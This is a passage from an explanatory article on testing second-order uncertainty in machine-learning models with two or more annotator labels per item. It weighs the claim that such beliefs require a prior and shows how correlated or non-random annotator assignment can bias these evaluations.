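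The last two methods derive the belief from how much predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random, or when the image is slightly altered. Updating those beliefs with an expert's label made the predictions slightly worse. With a fitted $\alpha$, the label reduced the excess loss by about 19%. Updating on a label is a practical test of second-order uncertainty, because a model whose uncertainty is too high or too low will give the label too much or too little weight.

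Temperature scaling alone slightly increased the calibration error for disagreement, to 0.066. It changes the class probabilities but still allows for no uncertainty about the split. The researchers also blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images and generated labels in proportion to the blend. Fitting $\alpha$ on this data reduced the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.036 with two labels per validation image and to 0.032 with five, so most of the benefit came from having a second label.

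### Whether second-order beliefs need a prior

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning second-order beliefs is "necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior", meaning it has to start from probabilities chosen before seeing the data. They argue that testing a second-order belief, which is a belief about label distributions, would require a sample of label distributions, and that no such sample can exist because each item has only one fixed distribution.

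This is right about a single item. Suppose the unsure model assigns a 50% probability to a yes share of 90%, another model assigns it 80%, and a thousand labels show that the share is about 90%. The result favours the other model, but it can't show that either probability was correct, just as one rainy day can't show whether a 50% or an 80% forecast of rain was right. Even unlimited labels on one comment provide only one observation of a label distribution.

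A group of items does provide a sample of label distributions. If a model reports the same belief for a thousand comments, the evaluator can check whether about half of them have a yes share near 90% and half near 50%. Losses that compare a second-order belief with a known distribution go back at least to 1971 work by Murphy and von Holstein, which Bengs and colleagues cite. Johnson and colleagues and Ahdritz and colleagues show that the evaluator can check some features of the belief without knowing any item's distribution, because two labels per item reveal the variance. Their results are consistent with the argument about single labels, since the 2023 paper considers only losses that use one label. But they show that the conclusion about priors is too broad when an evaluator can collect more labels and is willing to judge beliefs over groups of items.

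The choice of group still matters. Suppose that comments about politics all split 70/30, and that jokes split 90/10 or 50/50 equally often. The chance that two annotators agree is 58% for politics and 66% for jokes. A model that predicts 62% for both is right on average over equal numbers of each, but wrong about both. The evaluator can find these errors by checking each topic separately, but there may always be errors within finer groups that nobody has checked. Johnson and colleagues state that their error margins hold for items drawn at random, not for each item.

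A prior or some other assumption also remains necessary when the evaluator can't get a second label or when new items differ from the tested ones. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. By contrast, a hospital can ask several doctors to read the same X-ray.

### When two labels are not independent

All the pair methods assume that two annotators' answers are independent given the item. This assumption fails if the second annotator can see the first one's answer and sometimes copies it. On comments that all split 70/30, copying 19% of the time would raise agreement from 58% to 66%. The sure model would then score worse than the unsure one, even though the sure model is correct.

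How a project assigns annotators can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of younger annotators and 60% of older ones would call each comment toxic, and the two groups are equally large. Two annotators drawn separately at random agree 58% of the time. If the project always sends a comment to two people of the same age group, they agree 60% of the time, and the evaluator would see second-order uncertainty that isn't there. If it always sends the comment to one person from each group, they agree 56% of the time, which would imply a negative variance.

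The pair methods work even when annotators differ in strictness or skill, as long as the project draws both annotators separately at random for each item. Those differences are then part of the label distribution. If the same two people label every item, the evaluator learns only how often those two agree.

In existing data, the assignment may be unknown. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models similar experts as sharing a source of random variation, and uses this to predict what one expert would say given another's answer. Its algorithm recovered the groups of similar experts in artificial data, and the researchers also applied it to 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 natural images. An evaluator who found such groups could choose pairs so that members of the same group are paired only as often as they would be under random assignment.
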